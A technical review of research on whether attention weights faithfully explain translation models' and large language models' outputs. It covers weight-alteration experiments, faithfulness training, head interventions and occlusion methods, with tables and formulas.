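Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of a German sentence that means "and we want to make this material accessible to everyone". When their recurrent model produced "accessible", most of the attention was on the corresponding German word, "verfügbar". When they changed the weights so that "verfügbar" got no attention and "alle" ("everyone") got the most, the model still produced "accessible".

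They repeated the test on 139,465 output tokens, 68 per cent of them function words (including end-of-sentence symbols) and 32 per cent content words. They altered the weights at one step at a time and kept the original translation at every other step, so a changed word could not affect the words after it. The table gives the share of words that stayed the same.

| Weights at the altered step | Function words unchanged (%) | Content words unchanged (%) |
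|---|---|---|
| Shuffled at random, with a new top position | 33 | 6 |
| Equal for all positions | 53 | 11 |
| Top weight removed | 52 | 15 |
| Unchanged under at least one of these three | 68 | 21 |
| Only the top position | 71 | 83 |
| Top weight kept, the rest spread evenly | 86 | 86 |
| Only the last encoder vector | 20 | 2 |
| All weights zero | 9 | 0 |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention weights alone cannot reliably explain a translation model's output. They reason that one decision should not have several contradictory justifications. If the model outputs "accessible" whether the attention is on "verfügbar" or on "alle", a heat map that highlights either German word is a poor guide to why the model chose "accessible".

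The figures for content words also support a more favourable reading. If 21 per cent stayed the same under at least one of the three alterations, 79 per cent changed under all three. Removing the top weight changed 85 per cent of content words, and keeping only the top position preserved 83 per cent. At least 68 per cent must therefore have changed in the first case and stayed the same in the second, so for most content words the decoder needed the most attended vector and hardly needed the others. A reader of a heat map would assume roughly this, although the vector also carries information about neighbouring words.

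This mixing may explain the "accessible" example. "Alle" comes right before "verfügbar" in the German sentence, so its vector probably contains information about "verfügbar". Occluding "verfügbar" in the input would test this.

Function words remain unchanged more often because the model can predict many of them from the target prefix. The end-of-sentence symbol remained unchanged under at least one of the three alterations in 94 per cent of cases. Moradi and colleagues attribute this to hidden units that track the translation's length, and advise against using attention to find out why a translation stopped too early. Some content words also remained unchanged unusually often, such as "bit" (88 per cent) and "course" (87 per cent), which often complete a set phrase like "a little bit" or "of course".

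The decoder needs some information from the source even for function words. With all the weights at zero, commas were the only tokens that stayed the same. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the decoder never received an all-zero context vector in training and may have handled it badly.

### Why the counts are lower bounds

The 68 and 21 per cent are lower bounds on how often some contradictory set of weights gives the same word, because Moradi and colleagues tried only three alterations. A word that changed under all three might have stayed the same under another.

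A longer search would find more such cases, but some of them would mean little. If the two highest weights are 0.41 and 0.40, swapping them changes the top word, which counts as a contradictory explanation even though the heat map looks the same. The bound therefore applies to whether an alternative exists, not to how strongly the decoder depends on its weights. The effect of a fixed alteration, such as making all the weights equal, is a better measure of that dependence.

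The counts also include only changes in the model's top choice. A word whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40 may remain the top choice and go uncounted, while a fall from 0.31 to 0.29 may be counted because a synonym is now more probable. Serrano and Smith tested classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), but they warn that changes in the top choice are probably too coarse a signal for translation, because with so many possible outputs almost anything might cause one. Recording the drop in log-probability, as for occlusion, would avoid this problem.

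### The dispute over attention as explanation

The idea of altering the weights comes from Jain and Wallace, who used it on text classifiers to support their case against attention. They argued that if very different weights give the same prediction, they are just as plausible an explanation as the original ones. For each text, they searched for the weights furthest from the originals (by Jensen-Shannon divergence) that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In a negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive in both cases. Shuffling the weights changed this output by a median of 0.006. "Was" is an implausible reason for the prediction, but the output gives no grounds for preferring the original weights.

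Serrano and Smith tested whether vectors with higher attention weights are more important, which is an easier test than whether the weights explain the whole model. They removed either the highest weight or a random one, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In classifiers that attend to the sentences of a document, for 84 to 90 per cent of documents, neither removal changed the class. When only one removal changed it, it was usually the removal of the highest weight.

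They then removed vectors one at a time until the class changed. Removing them in order of the gradient for each weight often took fewer removals than removing them in order of attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. But in models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which is further evidence that mixing in the encoder is a large part of the problem.

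Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence from correlations but object to the altered weights. The components that compute attention are trained together with the rest of the model, so weights that a researcher sets by hand for each text do not come from any working model. They also argue that an explanation need not be the only possible one, since a classifier can reduce a 179-word review to a single number in many ways but uses only one of them.

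They therefore trained complete alternative models to imitate the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. On film reviews, they found a model whose attention differed from the original's by an average divergence of 0.41, out of a possible 0.69. Its F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Alternatives therefore exist, although training could not move attention as far from the original as Jain and Wallace had by changing it separately for each text.

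Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an alternative model. The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter. But weights can help another network without describing how the first one works, as with teaching a student model. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true explanation from attention.

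For some of the classification tasks, the dispute may be beside the point. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that equal weights did almost as well as learned ones at sorting news articles (0.960 against 0.964), and it is hardly surprising that a model tolerates changes to weights it doesn't need. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, showed that translation is different. They gave recurrent English-German models equal or shuffled weights at every step:

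| BLEU | Image captions | News commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 31.3 | 12.6 |
| Equal weights in training and translation | 20.9 | 3.9 |
| Equal weights in translation only | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Shuffled weights in translation only | 1.6 | 0.5 |

In comparison, replacing a film-review classifier's attention weights with equal ones after training lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points from 90.7. Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to how a classifier computes its weights. With a single text as input, each weight depends only on that text, so attention works like a gate, which scales each input up or down. In translation, the weights also depend on the decoder's state. They found that shuffling a Transformer's attention damages its translations too, especially when the shuffled attention is between the encoder and decoder.

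These near-total failures are compatible with the many words that survived in the experiment by Moradi and colleagues. They made the weights equal at only one step, so the prefix was still intact, and 11 per cent of content words survived. When the weights are equal at every step, wrong words enter the prefix and cause further errors.

Vashishth and colleagues make a convincing case that a translation model needs its attention weights, but this does not show that the weights rank the source words correctly. A model can depend heavily on its weights even when attention and occlusion disagree about the most important word. In the three-word example, the score depends on the weights, yet removing the most attended word raises the score.

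Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. They also found an exception in a classifier that detected diabetes from hospital records, where changing the attention weights did change the output, probably because a few words in each record were decisive. This may be relevant to translation, where a content word may often depend on only one or two source words.

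Reviews from 2026 still mostly side with the critics. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) says the evidence undermines raw attention as a causal explanation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits Jain and Wallace with showing that different attention patterns can carry out the same computation, and treats the dispute as a reason to intervene on heads instead of only looking at their weights. The advice to intervene is sound, but the claim about computation is too strong because, as Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out, finding substitute weights for one text at a time does not produce a second working model.

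### Training a model to depend on its weights

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, turned their earlier test into a score:

$$F(M) = \frac{\text{output tokens that change under every alteration}}{\text{all output tokens}}$$

The alterations are again removing the largest weight, making all the weights equal and shuffling them. A model scores 1 if every alteration changes every output word. The original German-English model scored 76 per cent on content words and 32 per cent on function words. By part of speech, its score was highest for numbers (84 per cent) and lowest for particles (13 per cent).

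The score itself cannot serve as a training objective, because it counts words and has no useful gradient. They therefore added a term to the usual training loss that penalises the model for giving its original word $\hat{y}_i$ a high probability under altered weights:

$$0.5 \log P_{\text{top removed}}(\hat{y}_i) + 0.375 \log P_{\text{equal}}(\hat{y}_i) + 0.125 \log P_{\text{shuffled}}(\hat{y}_i)$$

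Minimising this sum pushes the three probabilities towards zero. The researchers first trained the model to translate in the ordinary way, because it trained poorly when the extra term was included from the start. They also limited the term's size, because a logarithm has no lower limit and the term could otherwise have dominated the rest of the loss.

| | Czech–English, before | Czech–English, after | German–English, before | German–English, after |
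|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words that change (%) | 78 | 89 | 76 | 89 |
| Function words that change (%) | 33 | 82 | 32 | 86 |
| BLEU | 19.68 | 20.40 | 24.85 | 25.21 |

The BLEU scores are averages over three training runs, and the ordinary models got extra training to make the comparison fair. In one example, the ordinary model translated the German "es ist alles hier" ("it's all here") as "it's all right", and changing its attention weights made no difference. The retrained model translated the phrase correctly. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the extra term keeps the decoder from relying too much on the target prefix.

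Retraining made the attention weights slightly more spread out rather than sharper. For German to English, their entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sharper weights do not make the decoder depend on them more. Another model, trained specifically for sharp attention, had an entropy of only 0.14 but scored no better than the ordinary model for content words and one point better for function words.

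It is less clear that the retrained model's heat maps are more accurate. The training uses the same three alterations as the test, so the decoder may have learned to abandon its first choice whenever the mixture is unusual. There is some evidence of a broader effect, since training with shuffled weights only raised the share of function words that the Czech-English model changed under equal weights from 48 to 97 per cent. But equal and shuffled weights are both crude distortions, and a decoder could respond to both without the original weights ranking the source words any better. Comparing the attention weights with occlusion before and after the training would be a more independent test.

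*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) also changes the encoder, using recurrent classifiers designed to make the vectors at different positions less alike. Erasing vectors in order of attention changed these classifiers' decisions much sooner than in ordinary recurrent models. Shuffling the attention weights also had more effect, as one would expect when the vectors differ more.

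### Correcting the weights during training

Lu and colleagues altered attention for a different purpose, which was to find better weights and translate with them. They added a small network to a Transformer that produces a mask value $m_j$ between 0 and 1 for every source position at each step. The mask moves the attention weight $a_j$ towards the average weight for a source of $n$ positions:

$$a^{\text{perturbed}}_j = m_j a_j + (1 - m_j)\frac{1}{n}$$

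Training pushes the mask to damage the translation as much as possible, with a penalty for every value below one. Low mask values should therefore appear only where a change of weight does the most harm. The model then increases the attention to those positions:

$$a^{\text{calibrated}}_j = a_j\, e^{1 - m_j}$$

A mask value of 1 leaves a weight unchanged, and a value of 0 multiplies it by about 2.72. In the most successful version, the translation model learns at each step how to combine the calibrated weights with the original ones, and it trains together with the mask.

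The reported average BLEU score for Chinese to English rose from 48.24 to 49.00, but the four test scores in the paper average 48.83 and 49.59, which is almost the same gain. The same version gained between 0.38 and 1.44 points in seven other translation directions, with the largest gain for English to Romanian, which had the least training data. In one Chinese example, the ordinary model stopped after "heavy snow in countryside caused many deaths", with most of its attention on the end-of-sentence symbol. The calibrated model added the missing "traffic interruption".

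The correction was largest where the original attention was spread over many words. In the sixth layer of the Chinese-English model, the divergence between the old and new weights averaged 0.008 for the most concentrated attention and 0.032 for the most spread out.

These gains suggest that the original weights were not the best for translation, and that the decoder responds to changes in them. They do not prove that the original weights misrepresented what the original model did. In the snow example, the attention on the end symbol may correctly show why the translation stopped there. Some of the improvement could also come from the mask network's extra parameters or from training the two networks together. A control with the same number of parameters and a random mask would help separate these effects.

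The mask is also an imperfect guide to importance, so the method can give a word more attention because attending to it harms the translation. In a ten-word sentence the average weight is 0.1, so a low mask value raises a weight of 0.02 instead of lowering it. If the extra attention harms the translation, training will favour a low mask value, and calibration will then raise the weight to as much as 0.054.

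### Setting the attention to a chosen word

Equal and shuffled weights change the attention to every source word at once. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) describes a more precise method, which sets the share of attention that one head gives to a chosen set of positions $X$. To make this share equal $C$, the raw score of each position in the set becomes

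$$\tilde{e} = \log\left(\frac{C}{|X|\,(1 - C)} \sum_{k \notin X} \exp(e_k)\right)$$

and all the other raw scores stay the same. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, giving the third word 90 per cent of the attention means raising its score to about 4.5. The first two words then share the remaining 10 per cent in the same proportions as before.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) uses this method to separate three properties that the wider dispute often treats as one. A head attends to a word if its normal weight on the word is high. The attention is necessary if performance falls when that weight is set to 0.01, and beneficial if performance improves when it is set to 0.99. The paper applies the method to pronouns whose translation depends on an earlier sentence, but the same procedure would work in cross-attention.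 For example, one could set a single head's weight on "teacher" to 0.01 when the model predicts "Lehrer", and compare the drop in probability with the effect of occluding "teacher".

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried a gentler change in decoder-only language models. They added a constant to the raw attention scores of function words and punctuation in every layer and head, which raised the average attention to them by 16 to 24 per cent. This had no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, seemed to harm the larger one, and had mixed effects on OPT. They conclude that these words contribute through the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive.

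That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the test supports. In OPT, the average weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, which is small compared with removing the top weight. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase only for words five tokens back, while the words for which they found no effect were 40 to 90 tokens back.

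## How to repeat the comparison when a large language model translates

Most large language models have a decoder but no encoder. To translate, such a model processes one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) made up of an instruction, the source sentence and the target prefix. For one of the earlier examples, the sequence might be "Translate into German: history is a great teacher. German: die Geschichte ist ein großer", and the next word should be "Lehrer".

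There is no separate cross-attention to read. Each attention head spreads a total weight of one over everything that came before:

$$\sum_{j \in \text{instruction}} \alpha_{ij} + \sum_{j \in \text{source}} \alpha_{ij} + \sum_{j \in \text{prefix}} \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

The word "teacher" therefore shares attention with "Translate", a colon, "großer" and the first token, which is usually a special symbol marking the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that this token receives almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt to the largest Llama 3.1 model. In one head of the smaller model Gemma 7B, they found that the first token had the shortest value vector, so attending to it changes very little. It seems to serve the same purpose as the end tokens in encoder-decoder models.

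Information also moves differently between the source words. In an encoder, every source vector can draw on the whole sentence, but in a large language model it can draw only on earlier positions. The vector for "history" therefore contains nothing about "teacher", which comes later. The vectors for "teacher" and for the tokens after the source, such as "German:", may contain information about all five words. The model can get information about the source from those tokens after it without attending to any source word.

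### Cutting out the source columns

The attention matrix for the comparison has target tokens as rows and source tokens as columns. To select the columns, the researcher has to record where the source sentence starts and ends in the prompt. Each row holds the attention weights from the position that predicts the target token, as in encoder-decoder models. For example, the row for "Lehrer" comes from the position of the preceding word, "großer", and the row for the first target word comes from the last token of the prompt.

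Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, extract the source columns in this way for a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The language model Gemma-4 E4B drafts a few words at a time, and the system discards the draft from the point where attention moves to source words that are not yet available. On 78 test prompts, only 17 per cent of the attention fell on the source, while 81 per cent fell on the rest of the prompt (including the translation so far) and 2 per cent on the new draft. These figures come from heads selected for following the source, so the source's share might well be even lower in an average over all heads.

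Fuxa and Macháček do not rescale the source weights to sum to one. For a comparison with occlusion, rescaling makes no difference to the ranking of source words within one row. But it does matter whether one rescales before or after averaging the heads. Here are invented weights for two heads, with nothing on the other three source words:

| | teacher | history | Outside the source |
|---|---|---|---|
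| Head A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Head B | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.95 |
| Average, then rescale | 0.77 | 0.23 | |
| Rescale, then average | 0.44 | 0.56 | |

Head B hardly attends to the source, but if we rescale before averaging, it counts as much as head A and "history" ranks first. Averaging first is safer. The share of attention outside the source is also worth reporting, preferably split into the first token, the rest of the instruction and the target prefix, because attention to each has a different explanation.

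Fast implementations never store the attention weights, so one has to recompute them from the queries and keys or switch to a slower implementation. Also, some models have layers that can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. With a long prompt, the source sentence may fall outside that range, and its weight in those layers will then be zero regardless of its content.

### Hundreds of heads

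The Gemma model has 336 attention heads, and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 1,024. Fuxa and Macháček kept the eight heads whose highest source weight most often fell on the right word, using word alignments from another language model, GPT-5-mini, as the reference. On held-out sentences, the eight heads did much better than all 336 together:

| Direction | Best 8 heads (%) | All 336 heads (%) |
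|---|---|---|
| English–German | 90.4 | 68.5 |
| English–Chinese | 93.5 | 65.8 |
| English–Italian | 91.9 | 67.4 |

In an English-to-German test of the whole system, using all the heads gave translations of about the same quality (0.885 against 0.879 on an automatic measure), with slightly more delay. As with layers, the heads that align words best may not match occlusion best.

### Hiding a source word

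Occlusion should be limited to the source text. The instruction must be the same in every run, because without the instruction to translate, the model's output will change for reasons unrelated to any source word. The first token of the input also has to stay. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from the input to Gemma 7B, attention became much more evenly spread, and a small change to one word affected the other words' vectors far more.

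Deleting a source word shifts the positions of later tokens, as in other Transformers, and may also change how the tokenizer splits the surrounding text. An attention mask avoids both problems by keeping the word in the sequence while preventing later positions from attending to it.

Masking a word raises the attention weights on the other tokens, but in large language models most of the freed weight probably goes to the first token, where it has little effect on the output. For example, the one-layer model from before might put a weight of 0.80 on a first token whose value vector is zero, 0.15 on "teacher" with a support of 4, and 0.05 on "great" with a support of 2. The score is then 0.70. Masking "teacher" lowers it by 0.58, and zeroing its value vector lowers it by 0.60. Without the first token, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the score would drop by 1.5 with masking and 3.0 with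 zeroing. The choice between masking and zeroing may therefore matter less in large language models than in a model where the source words hold most of the attention.

### When the mask starts

Language models usually process the prompt once, cache the keys and values for every position, and read from the cache as they generate text. If the mask only starts when the translation does, the model has already computed the vectors for the tokens after the hidden word while that word was visible. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) points out that masking this late leaves the cached vectors unchanged and keeps the results of all earlier computation.

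*MEMENTO* (2026) deliberately uses this effect in a model that solves mathematics problems. The model summarises a block of its reasoning, and the system then hides the block but keeps the summary's stored keys and values. The paper calls keeping them critical. To test what the keys and values carry, the researchers recomputed them from the text of the summaries, with the original reasoning hidden. The summaries' words were the same, but the stored vectors no longer contained anything from the block.

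The same method works for a source word. One run masks the word from the start of the prompt, and another masks it only from the first target position. In an invented example, the model translates "teacher" as "Lehrer" with a probability of 0.90 when nothing is masked, 0.60 with the late mask and 0.15 with the early one. The early mask lowers the probability by 0.75, which is the word's importance. The late mask lowers it by 0.30, which is the part that depends on attending to the word's own position during the translation. Attention weights on "teacher" describe only this direct route, so they should match the late-mask result better. A large gap between the two results means that much of the information travelled through other tokens.

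Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, masked the instructions and examples in a translation prompt from a chosen layer upwards. In a 32-layer LLaMA model, masking from about layer 18 for English to French, or layer 14 for French to English, hardly affected the translations, because the other tokens already carried the task information by then. When the mask also covered the source sentence, the same model's translations stayed below their normal quality however late the masking began. A mask that skips the early layers would therefore badly understate the importance of an instruction, and could understate that of a source word to a lesser extent.

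### Evidence from translation

Several studies have looked for the attention heads that matter for translation. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA-2 7B single words to translate. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output for a prompt that did not ask for a translation. This made a noticeable difference for fewer than 5 per cent of the heads. Some of these heads attended mainly to the source word, others to cues such as the name of the target language or a colon, and others to neighbouring tokens. A head can therefore be important for translation even if it gives the source word little attention.

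*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to whole sentences in 20 translation directions. It used prompts with five example translations and corrupted the examples either by putting them in the wrong languages or by replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language. Restoring the normal output of a few heads, fewer than 1 per cent, recovered much more of the correct word's probability than restoring others. The heads that carried the target language were mostly different from those that carried the equivalence in meaning, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.13 between the top 5 per cent of each.

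Their method for choosing where to measure would also be useful with occlusion. Using forced decoding, they compared the model's predictions under the normal and spoiled prompts at every target position, and kept the position where the predictions differed most. Similarly, one could hide the whole source and analyse the target words whose predictions change most. This would leave out many words that the model can predict from the prefix alone.

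*Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a small set of heads that map source tokens to target tokens in every language model studied. Removing these heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing randomly chosen other heads had little effect. This is better evidence than a good alignment score because it shows that translation depends on these heads. But removing a head also removes everything else it does, so the result does not establish that the source word a head attends to most is the one whose removal would affect the translation most.

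The source's total share of the contributions can also be informative. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) traced contributions through the layers of LLaMA-2 and of Tower, a version adapted for translation, using the sizes of vectors instead of raw attention weights. Their prompts contained five example translations. In one case, the model copied the first example's translation, and the source contributed only about a quarter as much as that example. The task description contributed little even though it came at the start of the prompt, so early tokens do not automatically score highly when the method accounts for the vectors.

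The comparison is simpler if the prompt contains no examples, since the model may take a target word from one of them. The target prefix is harder to avoid, and *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) argues that language models rely on it too much when they translate. Its remedy includes shifting attention towards the part of the source that corresponds to the current target word.

### Heads that attend without effect

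*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* provides the most detailed recent evidence on attention weights in translation. It covers four language models, four translation directions out of English, and 50 combinations of model, direction and type of ambiguity. A typical case is the English "it", whose German translation depends on the gender of a noun in an earlier sentence. The model scores several translations that differ in one word, and it succeeds if it gives the right one the highest probability.

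The previous section described the basic intervention, which forces one head to put 99 per cent of its attention on a chosen word. Trying this for every head and every pair of related words takes thousands of runs even for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers therefore estimated the effects with gradients. They computed the loss

$$L = \max\Big(0,\; \max_k P(\text{wrong word}_k) - P(\text{right word})\Big)$$

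and measured how it would change with a slight increase in each attention weight. They then ran the real intervention only on the most promising cases: 3 per cent of them for gender and auxiliary verbs, and 15 per cent for formality and inflection, where there were fewer cases to begin with. This cut the computation by more than 96 per cent.

They checked the shortcut against full sets of interventions, and against a more limited set for the largest model. Its average precision for finding helpful changes was between 0.45 and 0.68 in seven tests, where 1 is perfect. A loss based only on the probability of the right word scored below 0.04 in six of the seven. The results apparently depend heavily on whether the loss measures support for a word alone or support for it over its rivals, and the same is probably true of occlusion. The gradients were also unreliable for individual examples, where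 they could change sign as the attention weight increased, and were useful only when averaged over many examples.

Many heads gave the relevant word a high attention weight, but raising that weight did not improve accuracy. The researchers varied the weight in two such heads from 1 to 99 per cent, and accuracy never moved clearly outside the margin of error. They suspect that other heads serve the same function. If so, the word may be essential even though this head's attention to it is not. Occlusion hides the word from all the heads at once, so it would detect importance that changing one head would not.

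Other heads did respond when the researchers trained four head-and-word combinations, one at a time, to attend more strongly to the relevant word. Accuracy on the German pronoun test rose by 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points from 83.1 per cent, with little change in general translation quality. The heads with the highest attention are therefore often not the ones where more attention helps, which is another reason to be careful about picking heads by their average weight.

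### Evidence from other tasks

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, tested a simple way of combining attention across layers on question answering. For each input token, they take the highest weight from any head in a layer, mix it with a constant so that no layer can reduce the score to zero, and multiply the results over all the layers:

$$C_j = \prod_{\ell} \Big(0.8\, \max_h \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_j + 0.2\Big)$$

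The method first adds a small correction for attention to earlier output, though this made almost no difference. A token scores highly only if, in most layers, at least one head attends to it strongly.

The test used Llama 3.1-8B and 350 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. The researchers masked 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent of the passage, starting with either the most or the least important tokens. They then measured how closely the new answer matched the original, using the word-overlap score ROUGE-L. The table gives averages over the whole range of masking, relative to the score with nothing masked. A good explanation has a low figure when the most important tokens are masked first and a high figure when the least important are masked first.

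| Method | Most important tokens masked first | Least important masked first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention consistency | 0.619 | 0.933 | 0.315 |
| AttnLRP, based on gradients | 0.609 | 0.932 | 0.323 |
| Attention rollout | 0.823 | 0.906 | 0.082 |
| AtMan, which alters attention to one token at a time | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |

Attention consistency and rollout start from the same weights, so how the weights are combined makes a large difference. AtMan is the closest of the four methods to occlusion, so its poor result is surprising. One possible reason is that AtMan changes one token at a time, while the test masks up to a fifth of the passage, about 34 tokens on average. If several tokens carry the same information, changing only one would have little effect, and AtMan would give each of them a low score.

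Lan and colleagues describe the mask as a change made during generation. They say that no position can attend to a masked token, but also that the token becomes invisible for the later steps of generation, so it is unclear whether the mask already applies while the model processes the passage. If it does not, the test mostly measures the direct route from the answer to each token, which would favour attention-based explanations.

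*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, which learns how much to trust each head, gives a piece of the input, $s$, the score

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_s$$

where $\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_s$ is the attention that a head pays to $s$, averaged over the output tokens, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient. To learn the coefficients, the researchers masked random halves of the input in all layers and recorded the probability of the original output. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, and chose the coefficients so that the total score of the visible pieces correlated as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the output.

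On new examples from summarisation and question answering, the learned scores predicted the effect of removing text about as well as a separate model fitted to many removals for each example. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average of the attention heads did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself.

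Such a fit shows that the attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of removing words, once one knows which heads to use. It does not make the plain average a good explanation. Nor does a large coefficient prove that a head affects the output, since the head could merely attend to the same words as the heads that do.

For translation, one could fit the coefficients to the effects of masking source words and test them on other sentences. The natural baseline is the plain average of the same heads. Refitting the coefficients with the attention weights swapped between target words, as in the stricter baseline described earlier, would show whether the fit captures anything specific to individual target words.
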